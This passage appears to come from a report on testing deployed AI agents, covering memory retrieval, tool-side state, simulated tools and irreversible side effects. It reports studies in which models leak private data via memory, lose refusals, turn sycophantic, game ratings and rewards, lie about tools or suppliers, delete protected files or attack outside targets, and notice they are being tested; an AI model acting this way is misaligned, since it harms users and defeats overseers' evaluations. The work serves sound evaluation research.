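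The software must then find the right notes in the store. *Leveraging Approximate Caching for Faster Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the usual method. An embedding model, which is a separate neural network, turns each piece of text into a vector (a long list of numbers), so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. A database stores the vectors. When a message arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, the database returns the pieces of text with the closest vectors, and the software combines them with the message into one prompt.

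A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a message with vector $q$ and a note with vector $m$, it is

$$s(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert m \rVert},$$

which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they have little in common. The harness might insert the $k$ notes with the highest scores, or every note above some threshold, and it might favour recent notes.

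The inserted text can be very short. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial memory systems on questions about moral dilemmas. Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 memories per question, or 47 tokens, while MemOS supplied 2.5 memories and Zep 3.8. The researchers listed the memories as bullet points before the question. Other harnesses put memories in the system prompt, and some don't search at all. OpenClaw agents, for example, read their memory directly from plain text files.

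Suppose the shop agent's harness inserts the two highest-scoring notes into the context. On day 31 the owner writes, "We're nearly out of mugs. Please order more." The memory store holds three notes that morning, and the agent adds a fourth at noon after reading an email from Brightwell, the pottery that makes the mugs.

| Note | Similarity to the owner's message | Inserted in the morning | Inserted in the afternoon |
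|---|---|---|---|
| Brightwell delivers about a week late | 0.81 | yes | yes |
| The storeroom has space for only 40 mugs | 0.74 | yes | no |
| The checkout code changed on day 21 | 0.28 | no | no |
| Brightwell gives 15% off orders of 200 mugs | 0.78 | not yet written | yes |

In the morning the agent would probably order 40 mugs or fewer. In the afternoon the same message produces a context that includes a discount on 200 mugs but not the storage limit. The note about the storeroom still exists, but it has dropped to third place, and the harness inserts only two notes.

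### Where the replay claim stops

Write $u$ for the conversation so far, $M$ for the contents of the store, and $R$ for the rule that picks notes and formats them. The model receives

$$c = u \oplus R(u, M),$$

where $\oplus$ means that the harness joins the two texts. By the replay claim, a tester who saved the full prompt from the morning, including its two notes, could delete the store and still reproduce that call exactly.

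The next call is different, because the harness searches again with a new message. In the formula for a run, the store enters through the harness's function $g$. To reproduce later calls, a tester has to copy:

- every note, with its vector and its date
- the embedding model that turns new messages into vectors
- the index and the retrieval rule, including the number of notes, any threshold or preference for recent notes, and the wording and position of the inserted text
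- the model and instructions that decide what to write, if the test continues long enough for new notes to matter

The search itself is probably the tester's smallest concern. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) ran the same embeddings through several types of index, including approximate ones, which save time by comparing the query with only some of the vectors. Each type returned identical results on every run, on CPUs and on GPUs. However, an approximate index can depend on the order in which notes were added, so copying the index is safer than rebuilding it.

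Suppose two shops' agents have identical contexts, but only one agent's memory store contains the note about the storeroom, and its harness hasn't loaded that note yet. If both owners send the same unrelated message, the agents have the same behaviour distribution. If both owners ask for more mugs, one harness loads the note and its agent learns of the limit, while the other agent doesn't, so the context they shared wasn't enough to predict the next one.

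Replays can also damage the store. If a tester runs 1,000 replays that can all write notes, the last may retrieve what the first 999 saved. The replays are then no longer independent, so the tester needs to make the store read-only or restore it after each replay.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT at first saved memories only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that builds memories from past chats. The 2026 version also revises them as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The context of a user's next chat can therefore change even if the user has written nothing since the last one.

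The same announcement shows ChatGPT answering a question about what to buy for an automatic flash on an underwater camera. Without memory, it gives a general shopping list, but with memory it names a trigger that fits the user's Sony camera and its housing.

Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the headline of Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that OpenAI admits users can't see everything it remembers. According to an OpenAI help page, the places where remembered information may be include saved memories, old chats, files and connected apps. Copying the visible summary is therefore unlikely to copy everything ChatGPT has stored.

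Claude has two memory mechanisms, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It can search a user's past chats through a tool call that the user can see, and it saves separate topics as the conversation goes on. Under the older system, Claude wrote a summary of the user's chats outside projects (folders of related chats), which it updated every 24 hours, and each project had its own summary.

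The rule for combining memories has changed too. In August 2026, Anthropic described each project's memory as separate from other chats. By November, Claude was using the project's memory together with the user's general memory unless the user had turned that off. The same message in the same project could therefore bring in different notes in August and November, even if nobody had edited them.

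Venkatachary (2026) writes in *Building Personal Intelligence* that a user's emails and photos often exceed Gemini's million-token window by orders of magnitude. Google therefore uses "context packing", in which software finds and condenses the relevant pieces for each request. Gemini can miss some of them, so a summary of last month's activities may cover only a fraction of the month. It can also rely too heavily on what it finds, such as by planning a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them. Gemini also draws on past chats without being asked. When 9to5Google (2026) reported that this feature was reaching free users, the rollout did not yet include Europe, so the same message could result in different contexts depending on where the user lived.

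An outside tester can't copy any of these stores completely. Starting a Claude chat with memory turned off makes the context easier to reproduce, but the result then applies only to chats without memory. The provider is much better placed because it can save a snapshot of the store and the code that searches it.

### Behaviour as memory accumulates

Memory can change a frozen model's behaviour by changing its context. This effect is hard to measure by watching an agent over time. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an agent worked through the mailbox of an employee of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated over the 1,867 emails, but they also accumulated for an agent with no memory. The emails had become more numerous and more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

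The researchers therefore kept the questions fixed and varied only the memory. They fed an agent the first 200 interactions, froze its memory, and asked it 40 test questions without letting it save anything. They repeated this after 400 interactions, 600 and so on, with eight memory designs, including MemGPT, and three datasets: the Enron mail, a simulated medical practice and a simulated university registrar's office. They also ran the same model on each question with no memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and they could match the unsafe content to a retrieved memory.

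The rate typically rose as the history grew. In the two simulated offices, designs that searched widely through old memories reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5, while a design that kept only recent items mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. Shuffling the order of the interactions changed the size of the effect for some designs, but the trend remained, so the content of the memories seems to matter more than their order. In one of the paper's examples, a medical assistant answers a diabetic patient's question about medication with details from another diabetic patient's records.

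The rate is zero by definition when memory is empty, so some early rise is almost guaranteed. The more informative result is that the rate kept rising for some designs and not for others. The count also leaves out cases where memory prevented a violation. The stress-test questions had all caused a violation in a pilot run. Randomly chosen questions showed the same trend but lower rates.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran another test on agents that keep their memory in files. Each agent had saved a note describing a workflow that exposed passwords, and the researchers surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer conversations. Although the note stayed the same, violations became more common as the harmless text grew in all seven combinations of model and platform. The violation rate changed least for Claude Opus 4.6. The test had only 20 tasks, so a rate of 0.10 means violations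 in two of them.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B solve software problems for three rounds and save the strategies that worked. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. The strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%. The drop in refusals is 45 percentage points, which the paper's introduction misreports as 45%.

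That is a large change for a model whose weights stayed fixed. But this part of the study covers one model and compares the strategies only with a no-memory baseline. A control with the same amount of unrelated text would have helped show whether the strategies themselves weakened the refusals or any long stretch of coding material would have done so.

In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases by hand, each with a record of past actions and the feedback they received, and gave them to seven models. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had worked before, to the detriment of the user or the business. One medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the memories, no model gave an unsafe answer. Telling the models to treat the memories as references rather than rules reduced the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to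 51.4%.

The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent's safety every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request shortly before the collapse and received a high rating, after which it began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. That single rating appears to have caused the collapse, and a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Each checkpoint had only ten test questions, so the exact shape of the safety curve means little.

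### The same history as a transcript or as notes

A memory store rewrites the past as well as withholding part of it, and the model's behaviour can depend on which version it receives.

Bensal and colleagues generated conversations in which a user defends a mistaken belief, and then asked a model a related question. The model saw either the full conversation or the notes that a memory system had made from it. They measured sycophancy as the share of questions that the model had answered correctly with no history but now answered with the user's mistake. For GPT-5.2 on moral questions:

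| What the model received | Sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.0% |
| The full conversation | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% |

The differences were much smaller on science questions, at 1.1% with the full conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% with notes. Notes probably led to more sycophancy because the systems kept the user's claim and dropped the context that corrected it. Under Mem0, sycophancy on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user (43.7%) or pushed back (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake, because Mem0 recorded the admission.

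Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found a similar gap with real conversations. They recorded two weeks of chats from 38 students, averaging about 34,000 tokens each, and asked several models to judge everyday conflicts in which the person asking was in the wrong. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the student's full history made it 12 percentage points more likely to find no fault with the asker, while a memory profile distilled from the same history made it 45 points more likely. For Claude Sonnet 4, the increases were 2 and 33 points. Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern, changing only with the full history, and GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either.

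Some of the effect may come from the text around the notes. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, mattered more than the profile's facts. When Bensal and colleagues varied only the prompt that presents the memories and the question, sycophancy averaged 1.84 times the full-conversation rate on science questions and 1.31 times on moral ones. A tester who copies every note but rewrites the sentence that introduces them may therefore get a different result.

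### Writing memories for a test

For a single call, notes are easier to invent than a 299-step history. There may be only two of them, and they aren't presented as the model's earlier turns, so the model has less reason to compare them with its own style. They still have the style of whatever wrote them, but the tester can write a conversation and let the real memory system extract the notes instead of imitating that style.

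This step also removes information that a tester would tend to leave in. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied whether memories of a user's private habits affect unrelated work. In one scenario, a user who likes to skim novels asks for a large merge of product catalogues, and the agent may choose quick validation instead of a thorough check. The first test used full memories pasted into the prompt, including the private situation, which made it clear that they were irrelevant. The second passed the memories through three memory frameworks, which often removed the situation and stored the habit as a general instruction. The agents chose worse settings in both tests.

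Their design also has a control that other testers could copy. Each set of biased memories had a neutral set with the same format, length and level of detail, so the researchers could tell how much of any change in the settings came from merely having memories. When they pasted the memories in directly, eight models moved 38% to 83% of the critical settings to worse values with biased memories, and 5% to 12% with neutral ones.

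These figures are for worst cases, however. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the scenarios and revised them over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible. It could also see the task while writing the memories, so the memories and the task sometimes shared words. When the researchers swapped in memories written for a different task, the effect shrank to 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and to 41% for GPT-5.4. *PersistBench* (2026) is similarly limited as an estimate of real rates, because it deliberately pairs open-ended questions with strong cues such as false beliefs or claims of expertise.

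Memories that are too bland or belong to the wrong person cause the opposite error. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a one-paragraph user profile followed by a message containing a doubtful claim. A profile that fitted the message's writer raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, while a stranger's profile hardly changed it. When 32,000 tokens of maths and science separated the profile from the message, the increase was only 3.87 points. The increase varied widely between models, from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic, and the researchers say the results can't give the rates for real users.

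The effects of age are harder to fake, because an old note may have gone through many rounds of summarising, each of which loses some detail. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), a mostly conceptual paper on memory drift, illustrates how the strength of a stored preference can shift in this way. In the shop, "the owner was annoyed by one late reply" might become "the owner is impatient" after a few rewrites. A tester who writes a fresh note about the late reply gives the model a fairer picture of the owner than the deployed agent has. To reproduce the distortion, the tester would have to run the summariser as many times as the real system did.

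People find synthetic conversations fairly convincing, though less so than real ones. Bensal and colleagues showed annotators 50 of their synthetic science conversations, and most annotators judged the conversation at least partly realistic in 90% of cases, compared with 94% for real chats. At least one of the four annotators called the conversation "very realistic" in only 38% of cases, compared with 96% for real chats.

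A test that runs for several steps needs a whole store, because the agent's own replies affect what the harness searches for, and the tester can't know in advance which notes it will retrieve. If the real store has 2,000 notes and the harness inserts two per call, the model will see at most ten of them over five calls, but they could be any ten. If the tester's store returns different notes from the real one in 2% of calls, then by the earlier lemma for errors in the environment, the rate of any behaviour over five calls could be off by up to 10 percentage points. That may be acceptable if the agent hides mistakes a third of the time, but for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, the tester needs a snapshot of a real store.

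## Files, databases and other state held by tools

A snapshot of the notes store would still leave out the shop's tool-side state, which tools read and change and which persists between model calls. This state includes the website's code, the order database, the running web server and the agent's login on the supplier's site. The context contains only what the tools printed about it earlier.

Suppose the shop agent ran the website's tests at step 290, and the context records that all 48 passed. An hour later another programmer edited the postage calculation, so one test would now fail, but nothing about this entered the context. At step 300 the owner writes, "If everything works, put the new version online." The model might publish at once with probability 0.7 and rerun the tests first with probability 0.3. If the replay claim holds, a tester who runs the model on the exact context gets the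 same two probabilities.

The result of the action can still differ. In the real shop, publishing breaks the checkout, and rerunning the tests reveals a failure that the agent can fix. In a test shop whose code still matches the recorded result, publishing works and the tests pass again. Copying the context fixes the model's factor in the formula for a run, but the environment's factor depends on the state of the repository. The checkout would break 70% of the time in the real shop and never in the test shop, although the model behaves identically in both.

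| Tool-side state | What the context shows | What may be true by step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | All 48 tests passed | Another programmer has edited a file |
| Database | A list of 12 unpaid orders | Three of the customers have paid |
| Running processes | The web server started | The server is still using code it loaded before the last edit |
| Logins | The agent signed in to the supplier's site | The session has expired |

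### Stale observations

Old tool results can also mislead the model. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) calls a result stale if it is still in the context but reading the same source again would return something different. In the paper's example, an agent that maintains a shop reads a settings file in which free shipping starts at 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent's knowledge. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent wrongly says no.

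The effect was measured with 40 questions that need facts from several documents, each turned into a small folder of files containing a false fact. As soon as the agent had read the false version, the test software restored the true one. When the false version stayed in the context, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24 of the 40 questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 and GLM 5.2 answered 15. All three got all 40 right when no file changed, and again when the harness replaced the stale text with the current version. A one-line alert that the file had changed helped less, leaving each model with between 9 and 17 wrong answers.

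These rates don't represent ordinary work, because every task had a file that changed at the worst moment. A tester can reproduce the wrong answers from the tokens alone, since they contain the stale text, but needs the files to know that the answers are wrong. For example, if the threshold in the test shop is still 100, "no" is correct.

A harness that refreshes old results creates a different problem for replays. The context at step 300 contains text that the tools didn't return when the model first called them, so a log of the original results doesn't match what the model read.

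Agents don't reliably recheck their environment before they act. *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which the environment changes during the task, found this to be a dominant failure. Models kept to their original plan and called the same tools with similar arguments, and one kept retrying a route that had become blocked. A test shop in which nothing changes would not reveal this weakness.

### Errors from the environment and errors from the conversations

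A tester can measure how much the environment matters by replaying a model on its own traffic, as Williams and colleagues did in their forecasts for GPT-5.4. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the rate of a misbehaviour when model $X$ answers conversations recorded from model $Y$, and $r(X)$ for the rate in $X$'s real deployment. The forecast used conversations from GPT-5.2, the previous model, and its error splits into two factors:

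$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{prefix error}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment error}}$$

The prefix error comes from using another model's conversations as the prefix, which is the part of the conversation before the new reply. The same model and software answer both sets of conversations. The environment error compares GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations with GPT-5.4 in real use, and would be 1 with a perfect replay, apart from sampling noise. The two errors can point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

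The environment error was the main error in the worst forecasts, including the one for calculator hacking, which was 21 times too low. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's 11.0 cases per 100,000 turns to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2. Assuming no change would have missed by a factor of only about three. The simulation did much better on another behaviour involving tools, lying about them. It forecast 198.2 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 206.8, up from 65.0 for GPT-5.2.

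"Environment" covers everything in the replay except the model and the conversation, including the serving software. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the mismatched sampling pipeline, which is a serving fault rather than a missing file, so the 21-fold error doesn't measure tool-side state. Calculator hacking involves a browser tool, so an unrealistic tool may have contributed, but the split can't separate the two causes.

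OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeats the comparison with GPT-5.5, after significant changes to the pipeline. The median environment error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content, which is mostly consistent with noise, and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, where several individual errors were too large for noise to explain. Something in the replay still differed from production, possibly the tools.

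Even so, the replayed chats were hard to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify complete conversations as real use or evaluations. It labelled 5.38% of its real traffic as evaluations, and 5.12% of the replayed traffic. For six groups of conventional evaluations, the share was between 98.9% and 100%, largely because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The false alarms in real traffic mostly came from users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

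The chats were a fairly easy case. The researchers had excluded conversations with attached files and all coding-agent traffic.

### Simulated tools

A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls that read or change state outside the conversation. Rebuilding all of that state exactly may be impossible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. When the tested model issues a command, the simulator writes the output that the command might have produced.

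They tried it on about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI's own employees. GPT-5.5 continued runs that GPT-5.4 had originally performed, and GPT-5.4 also served as the simulator. They gave the simulator four aids:

- The original run. If GPT-5.5 issued a command that GPT-5.4 had issued, the simulator could return the same output, and it could adapt the output for a similar command. This also preserved failures such as a service that was briefly down, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
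- The code as it stood at the time, including files that the programmer had not yet saved to version control, in an isolated container. The simulator could run commands there if they needed no network or outside state.
- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, to show what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator could look up what a request would probably have returned.

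In the shop, the simulator could actually run the website's tests in a copy of the code, look up how the supplier's site words an error message, and check today's stock without being able to place an order.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the shared history and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, in random order, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. A rate of 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. Each aid the researchers tested seemed to help on its own, and the benefits seemed to add up. The researchers had refined both sets of instructions over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the judge stricter.

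In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which first reported the simulator, the judge picked the simulated run 47.5% of the time. That rate fell to 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and was 42.6% for a later model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both later tests used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, so the fall may reflect a better judge rather than a worse simulator.

### What a judge's failure does not show

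The judge's score is an average over ordinary runs, but the misbehaviour testers fear is rare. Suppose a service returns a permission error in one of every 1,000 real runs, and half the time the agent reacts by searching for somebody else's password. The real rate of password searches is then 1 in 2,000, but the simulated rate is zero if the simulator never produces that error.

A perfect judge would recognise the real run in the one pair in 1,000 that contains the error and guess in all the others, so it would be right 50.05% of the time. Even over 120,000 pairs, chance alone moves the score by about 0.14 percentage points, so this judge's score could not be distinguished from guessing. The hypothetical error rate is close to the rates OpenAI is trying to measure. In the GPT-6 Astra simulation, 34 of 54,218 tasks, or 0.063%, were flagged for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly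 object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

The chat study gives a real example of similar averages hiding different rates of a rare event. Real and replayed chats looked like tests almost equally often. But in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. That is roughly 54 and 21 cases in samples of about 300,000 each, a difference too large to be chance.

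The score has other weaknesses as a measure of tool-side state. The two runs came from different models, so the judge could pick the real one by GPT-5.4's style, even if every tool output was perfect. The judge also can't check facts. If a simulated database reported that a customer's order had shipped when the real one listed it as cancelled, the judge would miss the error because the false answer looks normal.

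While GPT-5.5 repeats GPT-5.4's commands, the simulator can copy the answers from the original run. If GPT-5.5 does something new, such as opening a folder that GPT-5.4 never touched, the simulator has to rely on the other aids or make something up. The original run therefore probably helps least with new kinds of misbehaviour, which matter most and are likely to begin with a command that GPT-5.4 didn't issue. The sample may also be easier than average, because it included only runs for which OpenAI had the full state of the code.

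Comparing misalignment rates in simulated and real runs is a better check than the judge's score. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding runs with simulated tools, and its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the resulting rates as just about within the error bars of the real ones. The comparison is less informative for rare behaviours. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 2,000 would appear about 60 times in 120,000 runs, and two counts of that size have to differ by more than a third before the gap stands out from noise. At 1 in 100,000, each set would contain about one case, which is too few for a useful comparison. For its chat experiments, OpenAI puts the method's limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

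Comparing two models in the same simulator is more reliable than forecasting an absolute rate, since many of the simulator's faults affect both models. On the same 54,218 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 serious flags and GPT-6 Astra received 34. The ratio could still be misleading if situations missing from the simulator would lead to more serious flags for one model than the other.

The two models may also differ in how often they suspect a test. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of its simulated runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced that traffic, so Astra's higher rate may mean only that it is more suspicious in general. Checking this would require Astra's real coding traffic. After the researchers removed every task on which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious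 flags than Sol.

Simulated tools can be easier to spot when the simulation doesn't start from a real run. The same system card describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which language models simulated every tool call. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when its instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies. The institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions, so it's unclear how well the 60 attacks predict its behavior on real networks.

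### Copying the state or imitating it

Copying avoids most of these problems for anything that runs on the agent's own machine, if the copy is complete. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that the state of a sandbox (an isolated environment for running an agent's commands) includes its files and the memory of its running processes. Some coding agents restore only the files, using the version-control program Git. In the shop, this would return the price file to its old contents while the web server kept the new price in memory, a combination that never existed in the real shop.

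Snapshot tools cover different parts of this state. According to *DeltaBox*, a file-system snapshot with Btrfs or LVM takes 10 to 100 milliseconds but misses processes, while a snapshot of a small virtual machine with Firecracker takes 0.2 to 2 seconds and captures processes but not the file system. A tester needs the files and processes captured at the same moment.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves files and process memory together and can start several separate branches from one saved point. It records only what has changed since the last snapshot, which added 1% to 3% to the running time of the paper's system and database administration tasks. With overhead that low, a team could save its state at many steps and let a tester choose later which one to replay.

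Databases and other services on someone else's machine often can't take snapshots on request. For supported services, Planarian instead records how to reverse each change that the agent makes. With a database, it saves the old values of the rows the agent is about to overwrite. This undoes the agent's own edits, but it doesn't return the whole database to its earlier state. An order that a customer placed in the meantime would still be there. (The next section covers changes that nobody can undo.)

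The context has to match the copy as well. Guo and colleagues note that after a restore, the history of tool calls may describe effects that no longer exist, and Planarian gives the agent a message identifying the state it is now in. That suits an agent recovering from a mistake, but a tester should restore the context saved at the same step as the copy, because the real agent never read such a message.

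A tester who can't copy a service can use the real one, a program that imitates it, or a language model that makes up its answers. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) compares these options. Real services are the most faithful, but the easily accessible ones are often simple and read-only, and complex ones are hard to set up and log in to. Language models are easy to use, but they invent things and lose track of state, so an order might be paid in one answer and unpaid in the next. Programs behave consistently but usually take a lot of manual work to build. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) notes that programs can also act on a real database, so a payment stays recorded after the agent enters it.

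*MCP-Persona* (2026) tests programs that imitate 14 tools from the office software Lark, using 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. For each interaction, the researchers inferred the real service's prior state and gave it to the imitation. On two measures of text similarity, the outputs resembled the real ones about three times as closely as a baseline's did, largely because they reproduced Lark's specific error codes and formats where the baseline gave generic errors. Because the researchers supplied the right state, the result shows only how well the programs imitate Lark's logic. Even a program that imitated the logic perfectly would give wrong answers if the tester didn't know what was in the database.

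*EnvSimBench* (2026) isolates the same skill in language models. The model is given a state and an action and predicts the next state and the result, which are checked against a program. Each question covers a single step, so a good score doesn't show that the model could track a shop's stock levels correctly over 300 steps.

*Gecko* (2026) tests whether simulated tools change the verdict on a task. A judge model read runs with real tools and runs with simulated ones and decided whether the agent had succeeded. It recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools, and 87.5% of failures with both. The loss is modest for judging whether an agent can do a task. But the result gives little evidence of how often an agent misbehaves, since a simulator could preserve nearly every verdict and still never produce the occasional error that triggers the misbehaviour.

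Combining the methods works better than choosing one. Suppose the agent's final turn takes 40 tool calls, 36 that only touch the code and 4 that go to outside services. Suppose also that a simulator's answers differ from the real ones by a total variation distance of 0.01 per call. If the simulator answers all 40 calls, then by the earlier lemma any behaviour's rate can be off by up to 40 percentage points. If the 36 local commands run in an exact copy and the simulator answers the other 4, the limit is 4 points. OpenAI's simulator also runs local commands in the saved code and imitates the rest.

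A tester shouldn't copy everything, however. The shop's saved state includes the agent's login to the supplier's site, and a copied login may still work. If the agent decided to reorder mugs during the test, it could place a real order.

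## Effects of the model's actions on other people and systems

Restoring the shop's files wouldn't stop that delivery. Brightwell would already have packed the mugs and perhaps turned another customer away. The order is a side effect because the operator can neither copy nor reset what the order changed. A change that the operator could copy or reset would be tool-side state.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, make this test more precise. Exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state and the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. It also requires that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A backup can't ensure that last condition, so a change that can be exactly undone now may not be later. An email in the outbox is tool-side state only until the server delivers it, and a wrong price on the website only until a customer reads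 it.

A note left for another agent works the same way. The operator can delete it until the other agent reads it. After that, its text is in that agent's context and may affect what the agent does. If one company runs both agents and can restore both, the note is tool-side state even after the other agent has read it. Whether an effect counts as tool-side state therefore depends on what the operator can restore as well as on the action.

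Resetting can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy recovered the original text but erased whatever a colleague had written since.

When an action can't be undone, the operator can sometimes compensate for it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's state into its context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, and the world, which it can restore only in part. They class a sent email as compensable because a correction can follow it, even though the recipient has already read the original.

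### How common side effects are

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Of the 203 tools outside the safest class, they put 115 in the least recoverable class. These labels are drafts, and when one of the two reviewed 148 of them with AI help, 75 stayed the same and 67 changed to a less recoverable class.

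Agents use such tools much less often than you would expect from these numbers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls as apparently irreversible, such as an email to a customer. But if each of the shop agent's 300 steps had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 91% of runs would contain at least one such step. Real side effects are concentrated in certain kinds of work, and nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, so a shop agent that writes to customers all day would probably make more irreversible calls.

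Few systems can undo the effects of a model's actions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found rollback mechanisms in 27 of 435 works and reports that undoing an external effect is even rarer.

### One email to a supplier

Suppose Brightwell charges $5 a mug and the owner asks the agent to get a better price.

1. The agent writes that another pottery has quoted $4. This is false.
2. A clerk at Brightwell believes it and offers $4.50. Nothing in the shop has changed except the sent folder.
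3. The clerk's reply enters the agent's next context, where the false quote now sits beside the discount it won.
4. A month later the owner wants more mugs, and the agent either invents a quote again or doesn't.

If the clerk had phoned the other pottery instead, the reply might have been a price of $5.50 and a complaint. The agent would have made its next decision from a different context.

To see how much this matters, suppose the agent normally invents a quote with probability $p = 0.02$, but with probability $q = 0.9$ if its last order won a discount that way. Let $s$ be the chance that Brightwell gives in to a false quote. In the long run, the share $r$ of orders with a false quote satisfies

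$$r = p + s\,r\,(q - p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{p}{1 - s(q-p)}.$$

| How often Brightwell gives in | Orders with a false quote |
|---|---|
| Never | 2.0% |
| Half the time | 3.6% |
| Nine times in ten | 9.6% |
| Always | 16.7% |

The model is the same in every row and gives the same probabilities in the same contexts. A tester who replays the first order exactly will measure 2%, which is right for that context but may be an eighth of the rate in deployment.

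The tester could measure $p$ and $q$ by replaying two contexts, but $s$ depends on Brightwell. Nobody can send two different emails to Brightwell in the same state, because the second would reach a clerk who had read the first. A log doesn't help much, since it holds only the reply to the email the agent sent. The earlier error bound for a run depends on how far the simulated replies are from the real ones, which nobody knows here.

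The clerk may also be software. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart has AI agents negotiating contracts with thousands of suppliers. If Brightwell used such an agent, the tester might be able to call the same model but wouldn't have the agent's context, which could include what other shops had told it.

Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *E-Commerce Bench* by fixing the suppliers' behaviour. Each tested model runs online shops for a simulated year and bargains with suppliers whose prices and concessions follow set rules. A language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words, so differences in the results come from the tested model. Fan, Shen and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark because the language model that played its suppliers was random and open to manipulation. In the shop example, a supplier that is easy to manipulate belongs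 near the bottom of the table, and testing with one would exaggerate how often the agent lies. Fixed rules make the test fair between models, but the designers chose $s$, so the test can't predict how often an agent will lie to the real Brightwell.

### In-context reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a measured score in a way that defeats its purpose. The term usually refers to training, but a frozen model can do it too if feedback on its earlier attempts keeps entering its context. Alexander Pan and colleagues (not the Pan of the harness comparison) described this in 2024 as in-context reward hacking. According to the summary of their work in *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-4 agent that tried to increase engagement with its tweets also made them more toxic, and a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to get more of its task done.

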